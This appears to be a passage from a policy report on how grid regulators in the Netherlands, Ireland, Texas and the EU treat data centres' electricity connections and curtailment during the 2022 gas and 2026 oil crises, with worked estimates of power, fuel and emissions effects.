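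The data centre industry objected to being left out. Stijn Grove, who speaks for Dutch data centres, warned that critical digital services would expand more slowly without priority access to the grid, according to Computable's *Nieuwe hoop voor datacenters op prioriteit bij toegang tot stroomnet* (2025). The data centre company Equinix (2025) told ACM that its draft ignored the social importance of data centres. Eurofiber (2025), which runs both fibre networks and data centres, welcomed the priority for telecoms but called the omission of data centres a missed opportunity.

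The government's own IT office, CIO Rijk (2025), made the most persuasive objection. It explained that the state had consolidated 64 computer rooms into four modern data centres and halved their electricity use, and it asked ACM to put those four in the safety group. There is a good case for this, since the state needs them to deliver public services and they use little power. The same argument doesn't extend to a commercial site that mostly trains AI models.

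The Dutch list decides only who gets a new connection. A data centre that already has one keeps it, however many homes are waiting.

### Ireland: data centres must bring their own power

Ireland, by contrast, has a policy that applies only to data centres, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025). The energy regulator published it on 12 December 2025 to replace its 2021 rules. The criteria for applicants above 10 megavolt-amperes (about 10 megawatts) include new power generation on or near the site that can run on demand, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). Applicants must also provide new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of their yearly consumption. Network companies consider whether the local grid is already under strain.

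A data centre that draws an average of 90 megawatts uses 788,000 megawatt-hours a year, and would need about 631,000 megawatt-hours, or 80% of that, from new renewable supply. A wind farm of about 240 megawatts could provide this at a typical output of 30% of capacity. Under the policy, the data centre would also need generation that can run on demand, because the wind farm won't always be producing when the data centre needs power.

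The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that new data centres' generators will have to supply homes and businesses too. The regulator's earlier draft proposed replacing mandatory cuts in data centres' demand with this duty to provide generation or storage, according to Matheson's *Proposed Decision on Data Centre Connections* (2025). The draft also proposed new powers for grid operators to ask for flexibility.

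It makes little difference to a home on a winter evening whether a data centre stops drawing 90 megawatts or starts generating that much itself. It matters more for emissions, because the new generators will probably burn gas, competing for it with the power stations that serve everyone else.

### What governments asked people to cut in 2022 and 2026

Russia cut most of its pipeline gas to Europe in 2022. EU governments agreed to aim to use 15% less gas than usual between August and the following March. Germany limited the heating in most public offices to 19°C, banned people from heating private swimming pools with gas or grid electricity, and made businesses switch off illuminated advertisements at night. Most measures for households, such as turning down the thermostat, were voluntary.

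The European Commission told governments to be ready to stop cryptocurrency mining if they had to cut off electricity customers. France's savings plan included voluntary commitments from digital companies. But the EU set no bloc-wide target specifically for data centres.

That was a reasonable choice at the time, because cutting heating could save much more. If EU data centres used 70 TWh a year, cutting that by a tenth for eight months would have saved about 5 TWh of electricity. Even if gas plants had generated all of that electricity, the cut would have saved about 9 TWh of gas, or 2% of the roughly 450 TWh the EU wanted to save.

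The 2026 crisis was mainly about oil, after the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, so people had to cut travel instead of heating, which they had been asked to cut in 2022. In March, the IEA's *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* recommended that people work from home, drive more slowly on motorways, use public transport and avoid flights where they had alternatives. Pakistan and the Philippines put many government offices on a four-day week.

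The IEA didn't advise data centres to cut their electricity use, and doing so would have saved hardly any oil, because few power stations burn it. Moving data centres to backup generators would have made the shortage slightly worse, since most of the generators run on diesel. They would burn about 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so running 1 gigawatt of data centres on them would take 6.5 million litres a day, or roughly 40,000 barrels.

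US officials told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators during the July 2026 heatwave because electricity was in short supply.

### Why a data centre is easier to cut off than a home

A large data centre usually has its own high-voltage connection, so a grid operator can disconnect it without cutting off other customers. To cut 260 megawatts from homes that each draw 5 kilowatts, the operator would have to disconnect 52,000 of them, along with any shops and clinics on the same circuits.

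Data centres also have backup generators, and batteries that supply power for the seconds before the generators start. Few homes have either. Developers can pause training without losing much work, because they save copies of the model at intervals. A company can send users' questions to another site if it has spare servers there. In 2025, Google agreed with two American utilities to reduce its machine-learning work when electricity demand is high.

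Homes cool slowly. A well-insulated home stays warm enough through a three-hour power cut, while servers that keep running without cooling can overheat within minutes. In a short cut, a data centre without working generators may therefore cope worse than a home. Homes cope worse when a cut lasts for days, as it did in Texas.

In the Texas case, Crusoe, one of the data centre developers, objected to mandatory cuts, arguing that 30-minute shutdowns could damage servers and destroy data. The commission answered that developers had accepted this risk in return for a faster connection. That reply is fair to a company that chose a site beside a wind farm, but less fair to a customer who rents servers there and had no part in the deal.

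White & Case reports another complaint from developers, that data centres on shared connections must cut their use for free while Texas bars them from programmes that pay others to do so. The developers argued that this deprives ERCOT of demand it could control. They have a point, because a company paid to reduce its use gradually might start well before an emergency. But paying data centres for cuts they have already promised would charge other customers without giving them any additional reduction.

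Generators have limits too. They pollute the local air, permits often restrict how long they can run, and many sites store only a day or two of fuel. Switching to generators without warning can also endanger the grid. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to their own supplies almost at once. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to reduce generation quickly to keep the system stable.
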